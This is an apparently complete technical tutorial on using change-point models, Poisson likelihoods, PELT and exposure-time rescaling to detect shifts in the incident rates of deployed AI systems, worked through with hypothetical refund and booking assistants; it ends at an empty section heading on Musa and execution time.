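# Detecting shifts in AI incident rates after deployment with change-point models

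## Incident counts, incident rates and change-points

A deployed AI system can fail in the same way repeatedly, and the rate of these failures can shift when, for example, the developer releases a new version, the operator tightens a safeguard, or a different group of people starts using the system. Change-point models are statistical models that estimate when such a shift happened and how large it was.

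Suppose a retailer lets its chat assistant refund customers up to $100. The retailer found 20 refunds above that limit in April and 40 in May, after installing an update on 1 May. Customers held 1 million chats with the assistant in April and 2 million in May, so the rate was 20 per million chats in both months. From the counts alone, the retailer could not tell whether use had doubled or the assistant had become twice as likely to overpay.

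### What counts as an incident

An incident is an event, defined in advance, in which a deployed AI system caused or nearly caused harm or broke a stated limit. An incident report is a record of an incident. Many incidents have no reports, and a few have dozens. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from press coverage, held more than 300 incidents and more than 2,000 reports of them when *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed new rules for it. The number of reports per month in such a source depends partly on journalists' interest.

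Incidents are usually recurrent events, meaning the same system can have them repeatedly. For face recognition at checkpoints, McGregor and colleagues proposed filing repeated misidentifications as "variants" of the first case, because editors could not keep up if each one were reported as a new incident. That makes sense for a catalogue, but a rate must count every repeat, and most repeats never reach an editor.

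Definitions also differ on whether near misses count as incidents. McGregor and colleagues include "near harm", while the OECD's *Name it to tame it* limits incidents to events that led to actual harm and calls potentially harmful ones "hazards". The choice of definition can reverse a finding. Suppose the retailer's May update also added a payment check, which stopped 30 of that month's 40 excessive refunds before any money moved. Incidents then doubled from 20 to 40 if near misses count, but halved to 10 if only refunds that lost money do.

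So the definition has to come before the count, and it has to cover more than the event itself. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (September 2026), Pan, Hong and Xie ask for three things to be stated together: what counts as a failure, under which operating conditions, and on what evidence. For the refund assistant, the failure might be a payment above $100 that reaches a customer's account. The conditions would name the customers, the assistant's tools and its version. The evidence would be either the payment ledger or customers' complaints, which would give different counts because few people complain about being refunded too much. If the retailer leaves any of these open, the count can jump because someone switched from complaints to the ledger or opened the assistant to business accounts, even if the assistant behaves as it did before. An analyst who settles the definition after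 seeing the May figures can pick whichever version gives the preferred answer.

For example, Pan and colleagues distinguish a disengagement, in which a self-driving test car leaves autonomous mode, from a collision, and advise against pooling the two without an explicit model of severity. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) provides a template sentence in which the analyst fills in who or what is at risk, what exposes them, the countable harm and the period. The retailer would ask, "Each month, in how many of the chats where the assistant can pay refunds does it pay more than $100?"

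### From a count to a rate

Exposure is the amount of use during which an incident could have occurred. Mengesha and colleagues describe it as "the opportunity for harm to occur". Its unit depends on the system. In *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021) suggest using miles for vehicles and the number of calls for an algorithm, rather than calendar time. The incident rate is the expected number of incidents per unit of exposure.

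The notation is older than AI. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards agency, writes N(t) for the number of failures a repairable machine has had by time t, with time running only while the power is on. Plotted, N(t) is a staircase that climbs one step at each failure and stays flat in between. Averaging the staircases of many similar machines gives the expected count, M(t), and the slope of M(t) is the rate, λ. When the rate is constant,

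M(t) = λt

If t is measured in millions of chats and λ is 20 incidents per million, 2 million chats should produce 40 incidents. Pan and colleagues write that "without exposure, N(t) is not a rate".

Real counts scatter around the expected one, and the standard description of that scatter is the Poisson process, a model of events that occur independently of one another at a given rate. Under it, the probability of exactly k incidents in exposure t is

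P(N(t) = k) = (λt)^k · e^(−λt) / k!

where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. If the expected count is 20, the formula puts about 95% of months between 12 and 29 incidents. A month with 40 or more would turn up by chance about five times in 100,000, so the retailer's jump was no accident, whatever its cause. Smaller numbers are far less informative. When the expected count is 2, a month with 4 or more comes along about one time in seven with nothing changed. Precision depends on how many failures an analyst has observed, as NIST stresses, much more than on how many units were running, which is awkward for anyone watching a system that rarely fails.

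The assumption that incidents are independent is the weak one. If a customer posts a trick for extracting large refunds and it leads to the next hundred overpayments, monthly counts will vary more than the Poisson formula allows, which statisticians call overdispersion. The rate is still meaningful, since an expected count exists whether or not the events are independent. *Recurrent Event Analysis with Ordinary Differential Equations* (2025), for example, models the expected count directly without specifying how events depend on each other. But the Poisson margins of error will be too narrow, and an analyst who uses them will see changes that are not there.

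### Three factors behind a recorded count

The retailer does not see incidents, only the ones that somebody notices and writes down. The reporting probability is the chance that an incident ends up in the record under analysis, and with it the expected record becomes a product:

expected recorded count = incident rate × exposure × reporting probability

Mengesha and colleagues name these three factors, as do Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. If the retailer catches half of all overpayments, the 20 it found in April imply a true rate of about 40 per million chats. The recorded count could then rise to 40 in several ways.

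| What changed in May | Incidents per million chats | Chats (millions) | Share recorded | Expected recorded count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (as in April) | 40 | 1 | 50% | 20 |
| The assistant overpays twice as often | 80 | 1 | 50% | 40 |
| Customers use it twice as much | 40 | 2 | 50% | 40 |
| Auditors start catching every case | 40 | 1 | 100% | 40 |
| It overpays half as often, with four times the use | 20 | 4 | 50% | 40 |

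In the last row, the update was a clear improvement, yet the recorded count doubled. The count can also stay flat when the incident rate doubles, if the reporting probability halves.

More data of the same kind will not separate how often incidents happen from how often they are reported. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (Brennan, Bannick and colleagues, 2021) works through the standard model, in which true events follow a Poisson distribution and each has some chance of being recorded. The recorded counts are then also Poisson, and their mean is the event rate times the chance of recording, so many events rarely reported cannot be distinguished from few events often reported. Explanatory variables are of limited help. Brennan and colleagues simulated 50 observations in which one variable drove the event rate and another drove reporting. The uncertainty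 range for the effect on reporting always included zero, however strong the real effect.

Information from outside the counts helps. The retailer could audit a random sample of chats in full to see what share of the overpayments in them it had already found. Duplicate reports are another source of information. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022), a study of problems that residents report to their city, uses the first report to establish that an incident exists and the later ones to estimate how fast people report it.

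Detecting a change in the incident rate is easier than measuring the rate itself. If the retailer catches half of all overpayments in both April and May, the half cancels when it divides May's rate by April's. The analyst does not need to know the reporting probability, only that it stayed constant. But it is most likely to change around the time of an update, when the press is paying attention and the new version may include a new "report a problem" button.

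Mengesha and colleagues estimated the factors for conversations in which US users sought support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. They counted a response as bad if the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. They put exposure at about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and bad responses at 2.4 million and 4 million. Bad responses grew about 1.7-fold while exposure tripled, so the rate fell from 60% of these conversations to about a third. Over the same two years, matching entries rose from 2 to 12 in the AI Incident Database and from 8 to 77 in the OECD's news-based monitor, so the database counts alone would have suggested that chatbots were rapidly getting worse.

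The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's published figures to every other company's chatbots. The paper's uncertainty calculation gave 59% to the reading that exposure rose while harm per exposure fell, and 32% to no classification at all. The estimate assumes that ChatGPT's share of bad responses was 60% until July 2025, then dropped to 20% in August and 8% in October, in line with OpenAI's figures for successive models. On those assumptions, no month's share matched the 2025 average of one third. Comparing two yearly averages would therefore show an improvement, but not when it happened or how abrupt it was.

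### Steps, trends and dates

A change-point is the moment at which the incident rate moves from one level or trend to another. In the simplest case, a step, the rate is constant, jumps, and is constant again, as one would expect from an update that reaches everybody overnight. A gradual trend has no such moment. Pan and colleagues, analysing disengagements of Cruise's test cars in California from December 2017 to November 2019, estimated that the number per mile fell by about 7% a month. Over two years that adds up to a fall of more than 80%, with no single date of change. A model that allows only for a step will still produce a date when fitted to such a record, probably somewhere in the middle, and analysts will be tempted to attribute the fall to an event near that date.

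The two shapes can also occur together. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, set out a method for judging a measure, such as a new health law, that took effect at a known time. The equation, in the form that Lopez Bernal and colleagues (2020), in a corrigendum to the tutorial, substituted for a misleading original, is

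Y = β0 + β1·T + β2·X + β3·(T − T0)·X

Y is the outcome, T is time, T0 is the date of the measure, and X is 0 before that date and 1 after it. β0 is the starting level, β1 is the trend before the measure, β2 is the step, and β3 is the change in the trend. If an incident rate drifts down for a year before an update and continues at the same pace afterward, β2 and β3 are near zero. Comparing plain averages before and after the update would wrongly attribute the decline to it. The tutorial also says the analyst must propose the expected shape of the effect in advance, for much the same reason that the event must be defined in advance.

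All of this assumes that T0 is known. To test whether the rate changed on 1 May, when the retailer installed its update, the analyst compares the rates before and after that date. Often the date is unknown. A supplier may have altered a model without announcing it, or customers may have slowly worked out how to get around the refund limit. The analyst then has to try every possible date to find when the rate changed, if it changed at all. A year of monthly counts has eleven boundaries between months, and the largest of eleven differences will usually look striking even if the rate never changed, so the evidence for a change has to be stronger than it would at a date fixed beforehand. Even when the date of an update is known, the rate may change gradually. In a staged rollout, the developer releases an update to a growing share of users while the rest keep the old version, so the overall rate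 moves from one level to the other over days or weeks.

Retrospective analysis estimates change-points from a complete record, with data from both sides of any change. Sequential monitoring checks for a change as each new incident or block of use arrives, so it has to decide using the little data collected since the change. It risks false alarms, which signal a change when the rate has not changed, and detection delay, which is the time or exposure between a real change and the alarm. Reducing one tends to increase the other. Suppose a system averages 2 incidents a month and its operator raises an alarm in any month with 4 or more. If the rate stays the same, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 84%. Raising the threshold to 7 cuts that chance to about 5%, but if the rate then doubles, the alarm takes nine months on average to sound.

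## Estimating when a rate changed from a complete record

Suppose a travel company's booking assistant sometimes buys a ticket the customer did not ask for. The company has a log of ten million conversations, divided in order into ten blocks of one million. The blocks contain 4, 3, 5, 4, 4, 9, 8, 10, 7 and 6 of these incidents. The later counts are higher, but chance might account for that.

### One change at an unknown date

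In the simplest model, incidents follow a Poisson process with rate λ1 until an unknown time τ, and rate λ2 from then until the record ends at T. The best estimates of τ, λ1 and λ2 are the values that maximize the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed record under the model.

To build the likelihood, cut the record into slices so thin that none holds more than one incident. A slice of width dt before τ contains an incident with probability λ1·dt and is empty with probability 1 − λ1·dt. Multiplied together, the empty slices before τ come to e^(−λ1·τ), and each incident contributes a factor λ1. The same holds after τ with λ2. The factors dt do not depend on the rates, so they can go. With N1 incidents before τ and N2 after it,

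L = λ1^N1 · e^(−λ1·τ) · λ2^N2 · e^(−λ2·(T − τ))

Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log L = N1·log λ1 − λ1·τ + N2·log λ2 − λ2·(T − τ)

For a fixed τ, the derivative of this expression with respect to λ1 is N1/λ1 − τ, which is zero when λ1 = N1/τ. Similarly, λ2 = N2/(T − τ). So for any chosen change date, the best estimates of the two rates are the incidents per unit of exposure before and after it.

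That leaves the date. For each candidate τ, the analyst compares the best fit with a change at τ against the best fit with a single rate λ0 = N/T throughout, where N is the total number of incidents. The usual measure is twice the log-likelihood ratio, doubled so that it matches standard statistical tables:

G(τ) = 2·[N1·log(λ1/λ0) + N2·log(λ2/λ0)]

In the company's record, λ0 is 6 per million. A split after block 5 puts 20 incidents in the first five million conversations and 40 in the second, so the rates are 4 and 8, and G = 2·[20·log(4/6) + 40·log(8/6)] = 6.80. No other split does as well. (The last column of the table comes from a Bayesian analysis described further on.)

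| Split after block | Rate before (per million) | Rate after (per million) | G | Probability of this date, if there was a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 6.2 | 0.83 | 4% |
| 2 | 3.5 | 6.6 | 2.96 | 9% |
| 3 | 4.0 | 6.9 | 3.09 | 8% |
| 4 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 4.68 | 17% |
| 5 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 6.80 | 45% |
| 6 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 3.33 | 8% |
| 7 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 1.90 | 4% |
| 8 | 5.9 | 6.5 | 0.10 | 2% |
| 9 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.00 | 3% |

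The company has nine dates to try because it kept only a count for each block. If it had logged the exact position of every incident, τ could lie anywhere, but the company would still need to try only a finite number of values. Moving τ between two consecutive incidents changes the lengths of the two stretches but not N1 or N2. The second derivative of G there is 2·[N1/τ² + N2/(T − τ)²], which is positive, so G curves upward between incidents and is highest at an end of each gap. The best τ is therefore always at an incident or immediately before one, and a log of 60 incidents has at most 120 candidates. Dion-Blanc, Hawat and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple Change-Point Detection for Poisson Processes*, extended this argument, already known for a single change, to any fixed number of changes.

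If the rate rose, the best τ is just before an incident, because the quiet stretch leading up to that incident fits the lower rate better. If the rate fell, the best τ is at an incident. The gaps between incidents also limit how precisely anyone can date a change. At 8 incidents per million conversations, the gaps average 125,000 conversations, and the incidents alone don't show where in a gap the rate changed.

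### The penalty for searching

If the company had installed an update exactly after the fifth million and had planned to test only that date, it would have one comparison to make. When the rate is constant, G at a date chosen beforehand exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time, so 6.80 would be fairly strong evidence of a change. The probability can also be calculated exactly, without a table. With a constant rate and equal exposure on both sides, each of the 60 incidents is equally likely to fall before or after the update, and a split of 20 to 40 or more uneven occurs about 1.3% of the time.

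But if the company picked block 5 because it gave the largest G, it needs a higher threshold to allow for the search. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, tabulated thresholds for this, correcting tables from ten years earlier. They depend on how much of the record the analyst excludes at each end, where one side of the split would hold too little data. With 15% excluded at each end, a common choice, the 5% threshold for a change in one rate is 8.68. With 10% excluded, which matches splits after blocks 1 to 9, it is 9.11. Anatolyev and Kosenok (2009), in *Another numerical method of finding critical values for the Andrews stability test*, calculated the thresholds directly and got 8.86 and 9.32. Andrews's values are lower because he simulated them on a fine grid of dates, which misses some of the peaks between grid points. The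 company's G of 6.80 is well below all four thresholds.

The tables are too strict for the company, however, because they are calculated for large counts and for a change that could have come at any moment between the excluded ends. The company has only nine possible dates, which give fewer chances of a fluke, so simulation is safer. Each simulated record scatters 60 incidents at random over ten equal blocks, and the largest of the nine values of G is noted. Over many thousands of these records, the largest G reaches 6.80 in roughly 7 to 8% of them. The evidence for a change is therefore still not significant at the 5% level, but it falls short by less than the tables suggest. Searching for the date has raised the chance of a fluke about sixfold from the 1.3% for a known date.

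A cruder check supports the same conclusion. If the rate had been 6 per million throughout, the variance of the ten counts should be about equal to their mean, and the ratio is 0.96. A constant rate therefore explains the scatter well, and only the order looks odd, with the low counts first. If the company had seen twice as many conversations at the same two rates, G would double to 13.6 and exceed every threshold above.

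### How precisely the record dates the change

The standard error of each rate is the estimated rate divided by the square root of the number of incidents behind it, which gives 4 ± 0.9 and 8 ± 1.3 per million. This calculation assumes the date of the change is known. It also doesn't account for the analyst having picked the split that made the two rates look most different, so the true increase is probably smaller than a doubling.

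The uncertainty in the date itself is harder to estimate, because the usual formulas for standard errors need a smooth curve and G jumps at every incident. Akman and Raftery (1986) derived approximate intervals for τ and both rates in *Asymptotic Inference for a Change-Point Poisson Process*, and a test of whether the change came at one particular date. Most analysts today would instead bootstrap, which means creating many artificial records, estimating τ in each, and seeing how widely the estimates spread. With a single deployment, they can simulate these records from the fitted model, which here has rates of 4 and 8.

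When a record covers many systems, a better option is to resample whole systems. Li (2015), in *Recurrent-Event Models for Change-Points Detection*, did this for 42 novice drivers, drawing drivers at random with replacement and keeping each driver's sequence of events intact. This preserves any dependence among a driver's events, which drawing events one by one would destroy. The intervals are still somewhat too narrow. In Li's simulations with one change shared by 40 or 80 drivers, 95% intervals contained the true date 87 to 88% of the time.

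The Bayesian approach gives a probability for each date, which is often what people want to know. Raftery and Akman developed it for a Poisson process with one change in 1986, the same year as their classical intervals. The analyst begins with a prior, a distribution that describes what is plausible before seeing the data. For rates, the convenient choice is a gamma distribution with parameters a and b, whose mean is a/b, because the unknown rates then drop out of the calculation. If all dates are equally plausible beforehand, the probability of a change at τ is proportional to

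Γ(a + N1) / (b + τ)^(a + N1) × Γ(a + N2) / (b + T − τ)^(a + N2)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The last column of the table uses a = 1 and b = 1/6, so that the prior mean equals the overall rate of 6 per million. The split after block 5 gets 45%, and the splits after blocks 4, 5 and 6 get about 70% between them. To reach 95%, one has to include every split from block 1 to block 7. A company trying to work out which of several updates caused the trouble would get little help from that.

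These percentages all assume that a change happened. To test that assumption, the analyst compares a model with a change to a model without one. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the probabilities the two models assign to the record, each averaged over that model's unknown quantities. It is 6.6 to 1 in favour of a change if any change is known to lie after block 5, but only 1.6 to 1 if the change could lie at any of the nine dates, because the average then includes eight dates that fit the record less well. The averaging therefore penalises searching across dates. With all nine dates possible, the company would move from even odds to a probability of about 62% for a change.

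The Bayes factor is more sensitive to the prior on the rates than the estimated dates are. With a much vaguer prior, whose mean is 100 incidents per million, the same record gives a Bayes factor of about four to one against a change, because most of the changes that prior allows would have looked nothing like this one. The probability of block 5, given a change, hardly changes (it becomes 47%). Analysts who report a Bayes factor should therefore also report the prior.

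### Several changes

An assistant in use for two years may have had a dozen updates, and its incident rate may have moved several times. Adding a change-point can only improve the fit or leave it alone, so a search for the best fit with no limit on changes would end up with one wherever the count differs from the one before. The standard remedy is to charge for each change. The analyst chooses the number and positions of change-points that minimise

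total cost = C(segment 1) + C(segment 2) + … + β·m

where m is the number of changes, β is the penalty for each, and C measures how badly a constant rate fits a segment. For incidents, C is twice the negative log-likelihood, which for a segment with N incidents in exposure L is 2·[N − N·log(N/L)]. A change then earns its place only if it raises G by more than β.

Ten blocks have 2^9 = 512 possible sets of change-points, and a computer can try them all. A thousand blocks have far too many. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, introduced a method called PELT, for pruned exact linear time, that finds the best set without trying them all. It works through the record from left to right. Let F(t) be the lowest possible cost of the record up to time t. If the last change before t came at s, then everything up to s must itself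 be arranged in the cheapest way, so

F(t) = the smallest value, over all s before t, of F(s) + C(s to t) + β

At each t, the method looks up the earlier results and stores the best s. When it reaches the end of the record, it reads off the change-points from last to first. This procedure was known before PELT, and its running time grows with the square of the record's length. PELT added a step that discards candidates. If F(s) + C(s to t) is already at least F(t), before any further penalty, then placing the last change at t will always be at least as good as placing it at s, however the record continues, so the method can drop s permanently. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) notes that this often removes most of the candidates. If changes keep occurring as the record gets longer, the running time grows only in proportion to the record's length. In a long record with few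 changes, the method discards fewer candidates and takes longer, but its answer is still exact.

Binary segmentation, an older and quicker method, finds the single best split, then looks for the best split within each half, and stops when no split has a G above its penalty. It can miss changes that cancel out. Suppose an update tripled the rate for two blocks before a fix restored it, giving counts of 4, 4, 4, 4, 12, 12, 4, 4, 4, 4. The best single split has a G of only 3.2, because it leaves the bad blocks on the same side as some good ones. With a penalty of 4.6, binary segmentation would stop there and report no change. Two changes together have a G of 15.0, which exceeds their combined penalty of 9.2, so PELT would find them. This case seems important for AI incidents because a developer who notices a bad update usually withdraws it.

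The penalty matters more than the search method. Two common choices are Akaike's information criterion (AIC), which sets β = 2p, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which sets β = p·log n, where p is the number of parameters each change adds and n is the number of data points. In the booking example, each change adds a date and a rate, so p = 2 and the AIC penalty is 4. The BIC penalty is 4.6 if the data points are the ten blocks, but 8.2 if they are the 60 incidents. The change after block 5 improves the fit by 6.80, so it passes under AIC and under BIC with n = 10, but fails under BIC with n = 60. None of these penalties guarantees how often the method will find a change in a record that has none, so a simulation like the one above remains useful.

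Raising the penalty β removes changes in steps. For the ten blocks, any penalty above 6.80 leaves a constant rate. Between 0.96 and 6.80 there is one change, after block 5. Just below 0.96 there is also a fall from 9 to 6.5 per million after block 8, which few people would take seriously. In *Efficient penalty search for multiple changepoint problems*, Haynes, Eckley and Fearnhead (2014) devised a way to find all these steps without running PELT at every possible penalty. They argue for comparing results over a range of penalties, because the standard ones rest on assumptions about the data that may be false. Some numbers of changes are not optimal at any penalty. In one of their examples, a penalty could produce 7, 8 or 10 changes, but no penalty produced 9. An analyst has more reason to trust change-points that appear over a wide range of β than change-points checked only at a default setting.

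Exact incident times cause another problem when the model allows two or more changes. The model can isolate a single incident in a segment of almost no length, where the estimated rate is one divided by nearly zero. The likelihood grows without limit as the segment shrinks, so maximizing it always leads to such a segment. Dion-Blanc and colleagues avoid this by putting a gamma prior on the rates, as in the Bayesian calculation above, which penalizes extremely high rates.

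They also choose the number of changes without a penalty. They assign each incident at random to a training set, with probability 4/5, or otherwise to a test set. For a Poisson process, the two sets are independent and have the same change-points, with rates in the ratio 4 to 1. They fit models with one change, two changes and so on to the training set, rescale the rates, and keep the model that best predicts the test set. This method needs exact incident times. With block counts, holding out data would mean deleting whole blocks, and it would be unclear where in the full record an estimated change belonged.

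Bayesian methods can treat the number of changes as unknown. The slides *Multiple change-point analysis* describe a sampler that moves between possible histories of the rate by shifting, adding or deleting a step, and visits each history in proportion to its probability. Fearnhead (2006) showed how to draw from the exact distribution of these histories instead, which takes minutes, provided the segments are independent of each other.

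### Many systems with one record each

The booking assistant may run at thirty travel agencies, each too small for its own record to show a change. If one update reached them all at the same point in their use, their records can share a τ. *Parametric estimation of change-points for actual event data in recurrent events models* (Frobish and Ebrahimi, 2009) derives the estimates for many units that each have repeated events. The total log-likelihood is the sum of the units' log-likelihoods. For a given τ, the estimated rate before the change is the total of all their incidents before τ divided by the total of all their exposure before τ, and likewise afterward.

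Their method required every unit to remain under observation until after the change. Li dropped that condition, so the model can still use data from an agency that cancelled its contract early. Li also proved that only event times can be the best change-points in this case too, and compared a version of the model in which all units have the same two rates with one in which each unit has its own pair of rates and only the date of the change is shared.

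The first version can find a false change when units differ and some leave. Suppose one agency has 10 incidents per million conversations and another has 2, with equal use, and the first leaves after five million conversations. The pooled rate drops from 6 to 2 although the assistant's performance at each agency has not changed. Separate rates prevent this error but make the estimated date less precise. In Li's simulations with 40 drivers and a true change at 60 hours, the typical error in the date was about 5 hours when all drivers had the same rates and about 20 when each had its own. Doubling the number of drivers cut these errors to about 3 and 15 hours.

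The assumption of a shared date may not hold, because agencies whose customers mostly book flights might run into a fault at once, while those that book hotels might meet it months later or never. With only a handful of incidents per agency, there is too little data to estimate a separate date for each. Li instead assumes that the units fall into a few groups, each with its own date and rates, and estimates the groups and their members together. In seven simulated settings, this method found the right number of groups in 87 to 97% of data sets. It did worst where the groups resembled each other and incidents were few, putting about 80% of units in the right group and overestimating one group's rate after the change by 60%. Li, Yao and Zhang (2020), in *A change-point detection and clustering method in the recurrent-event context*, offer a method based on K-means, a standard clustering algorithm,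 with a test to decide how many groups to use.

Another option is between assuming one change date for everybody and assuming a few fixed groups. *Detection of onset of neuronal activity* gives each of a set of repeated nerve cell recordings its own change time and estimates the common distribution these times come from. A staged rollout has the same structure if nobody tracked when each agency got the new version.

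### False change-points

All these methods assume that incidents follow a Poisson process. If incidents are overdispersed or the rate drifts, more data will only make a false change look more certain.

The most common problem is overdispersion. Suppose holidays or airline strikes change the number of difficult bookings from block to block, so that the variance of the counts is twice what a Poisson process would produce. The simplest correction, variance inflation, divides G by the ratio of the actual variance to the Poisson variance. The company's G falls from 6.80 to 3.40, which fails the test even for a date known in advance. The analyst should estimate the ratio from the scatter of the counts around the fitted steps, because a real change would inflate a ratio measured around a flat line and so be harder to detect.

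The other common correction replaces the Poisson distribution with the negative binomial, which results when the rate varies between blocks according to a gamma distribution. If μ is the expected count, the variance is μ + μ²/k, where a smaller k means more variation. With k = 6, the variance is twice the mean at the overall rate of 6 per block, and G for the split after block 5 is 3.45. The two corrections give similar results here, but they diverge when rates differ widely, because the negative binomial's variance grows relative to its mean as the rate rises.

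Both corrections assume that the extra variation is independent from block to block, which is often false because one incident can lead to others, as when a customer posts a trick for extracting refunds. Errors can also trigger one another inside the system. In *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated self-driving cars in which a poor camera image can make the next stage miss a vehicle, which can then make a later stage misplace it on the road. In their model, each stage has a constant rate of its own errors, plus a rate that jumps after every error in the previous stage and then decays. They have to infer which errors are of which kind, because the log does not record it.

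The general form of such a triggering model is the Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events:

λ(t) = baseline + the sum, over past events, of α·e^(−β·(time since the event))

Here β is the rate of decay, not the penalty above. Each event directly causes α/β others on average. If α/β is one half, each original incident leads to an average of two incidents in total, counting itself, and counts over long blocks have four times the variance of Poisson counts. G for the booking record would then fall to 1.7.

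Dividing by four guards against false changes, but it throws away information that helps distinguish a burst from a lasting change, because the rate returns to its earlier level after a burst. Dion-Blanc and colleagues use this difference. Their method stretches time after each incident in proportion to the extra incidents that triggering should produce. This spreads out the expected bursts and leaves an ordinary Poisson process. The analyst looks for change-points on the stretched scale and converts them back to dates. The method works only if a change multiplies the baseline and the triggering by the same factor. It also requires values for α and β, ideally estimated from a period when nothing changed. In the researchers' trials, estimating them from the whole record as if there had been no change biased the results too much, presumably because a lasting rise is then mistaken for one long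 burst. When no period without a change is available, they try a range of values and keep the most likely.

Daily and weekly cycles need similar care. *Statistical Modelling of Computer Network Traffic Event Times* (2017) estimates the regular pattern of traffic, using PELT to find its steps, and adjusts the event times for it before studying how events trigger other events. Without this adjustment, the Monday rush in a booking assistant's exact event times would appear as a change in the rate every week.

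A smooth trend, rising about 9% per block, also fits the company's ten counts reasonably well. On the same scale as G, it improves on a constant rate by 3.94 with one extra parameter, while the step improves on it by 6.80 with two. After AIC's penalty of 2 per parameter, the step is ahead by less than 1, and Li, following a common rule, counts only differences above 4 as significant. So the company cannot tell whether the rate jumped after the fifth million conversations or had been rising gradually all along, and these would call for quite different investigations.

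More data would help to tell a step from a gradual rise, but only if the analyst fits both. Suppose the company had ten times as many incidents, 600 in all, and the true rate rose by a steady 9% per block with no jump anywhere. A test for a single step in the middle would then give a G of about 30, far above every threshold. PELT would probably split the rise into several steps and give a date for each.

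The remedy is to let the rate rise or fall gradually within each segment. *Example of Piecewise Weibull NHPP Change Point Detection* (2026), from the manual for the statistics program JMP, uses the dates of fixes to a braking system between September 2011 and May 2012. A single smooth curve for the expected number of fixes fitted the data poorly. Two curves joined at an estimated change-point fitted better, though the manual describes the data as sparse. A more flexible method, summarised in Statistics Views' *Layman's abstract for paper on estimation of the intensity function*, lets the rate vary in any smooth way apart from one jump, which a repair might cause.

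Once the model includes a trend, the analyst can test whether adding a step improves the fit. This follows the interrupted time series equation, except that the date of the step is estimated from the data. For the booking record, a step after block 5 adds about 3.2 to the 3.94 from the trend, which is less than the 3.84 it would need even if the company had named the date beforehand.

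## Measuring time by use instead of by the calendar

The travel company divided its log into blocks of a million conversations, so its time axis advanced with use. Any such axis is called exposure time. It advances quickly when many people use the system and stops when nobody does. Most incident records are organized by date instead, and an analyst who doesn't convert them to exposure time can detect false changes in the incident rate or miss real ones.

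Suppose the company launches a second assistant, for booking hotels, which sometimes books a room the customer did not ask for. In its first six months, customers hold 1, 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 million conversations with it. The rate stays at 5 incidents per million conversations, and the monthly counts equal their expected values of 5, 5, 5, 10, 20 and 40.

If the company treats each month as one unit of time, the best single split comes after month 4, where the average jumps from 6.25 to 30 incidents a month. G is 49, more than five times the strictest threshold in the previous section. PELT, with the BIC penalty for six data points, would add a second change after month 5. If the company measures time in conversations, the rate is 5 incidents per million both before the month 4 split (25 in 5 million) and after it (60 in 12 million), so G is zero, as it is for every other split.

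Counting incidents by date can also hide a real change. Suppose customers later hold 4 million conversations a month for three months, then 2 million a month for the next three because the holiday season has ended. An update at the end of the season doubles the rate from 5 to 10 incidents per million conversations. The company records 20 incidents in each of the six months, so no analysis of those counts by date could detect the change. On exposure time, there are 60 incidents in the first 12 million conversations and 60 in the next 6 million. This gives a G of 14.1, which is large enough to detect a change at an unknown date.

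### Exposure time and the offset

An analyst can bring in exposure by replacing each incident's date with the total use up to that date, and then running any method from the previous section on the new axis. The alternative is to keep the dates and use Poisson regression, which models the logarithm of an expected count as a sum of terms. For month i, with exposure Eᵢ,

log(expected count) = log Eᵢ + α + δ·Xᵢ

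Here Xᵢ is 0 before the change and 1 after it, e^α is the incident rate before the change, and e^δ is the factor by which the rate changes. The analyst fixes the coefficient of the offset, log Eᵢ, at 1 instead of estimating it, so doubling the use doubles the expected incidents. Pan and colleagues fit their monthly disengagement counts this way, with miles as the exposure.

The two methods agree because they have the same likelihood. Leaving out a constant, a month with Nᵢ incidents at rate λ adds this to the log-likelihood:

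Nᵢ·log(λEᵢ) − λEᵢ = Nᵢ·log λ − λEᵢ + Nᵢ·log Eᵢ

The last term contains neither the rate nor the date of the change, so it cannot affect the estimates. The other terms, summed over the months before and after the change, give the formula from the previous section, with τ and T measured in conversations instead of months. So if the analyst tries the same candidate dates, the estimated rates, G and the best date are identical.

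This is based on a general result, the time-rescaling theorem, which *On Firing Rate Estimation for Dependent Interspike Intervals* (2013) restates for the firing of nerve cells. If events come one at a time and time is measured by the number of events expected, the gaps between events are independent and exponentially distributed with mean 1. To check whether the incident rate has changed, the company can count the conversations between successive incidents and multiply each count by the estimated rate. If the rate was constant, the results should average about 1 throughout. A long run of short gaps suggests that the rate rose.

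The methods can give different results when the model includes more than a step change. A rate that falls by 5% with every million conversations would have fallen by 5% in each of the hotel assistant's first three months and by a third in the sixth. An analyst who assumes a constant percentage fall per month is fitting a different curve, with or without an offset. The choice between conversations and months also affects Bayesian priors. If a change is equally likely at any conversation, the sixth month gets 47% of the prior probability, because it holds 8 of the 17 million conversations. If a change is equally likely in any month, the sixth month gets 17%. Developers schedule updates by date, so the prior by month seems more sensible for updates.

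The coefficient of 1 is an assumption. In *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023) make the rate of events proportional to miles driven but note that their method could use other relations. Estimating the coefficient from the data can go badly wrong when use has changed only once. In the end-of-season example, use halved at the moment the rate doubled, so a coefficient of zero fits the flat 20 incidents a month perfectly with no change in the rate.

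### Musa and execution time

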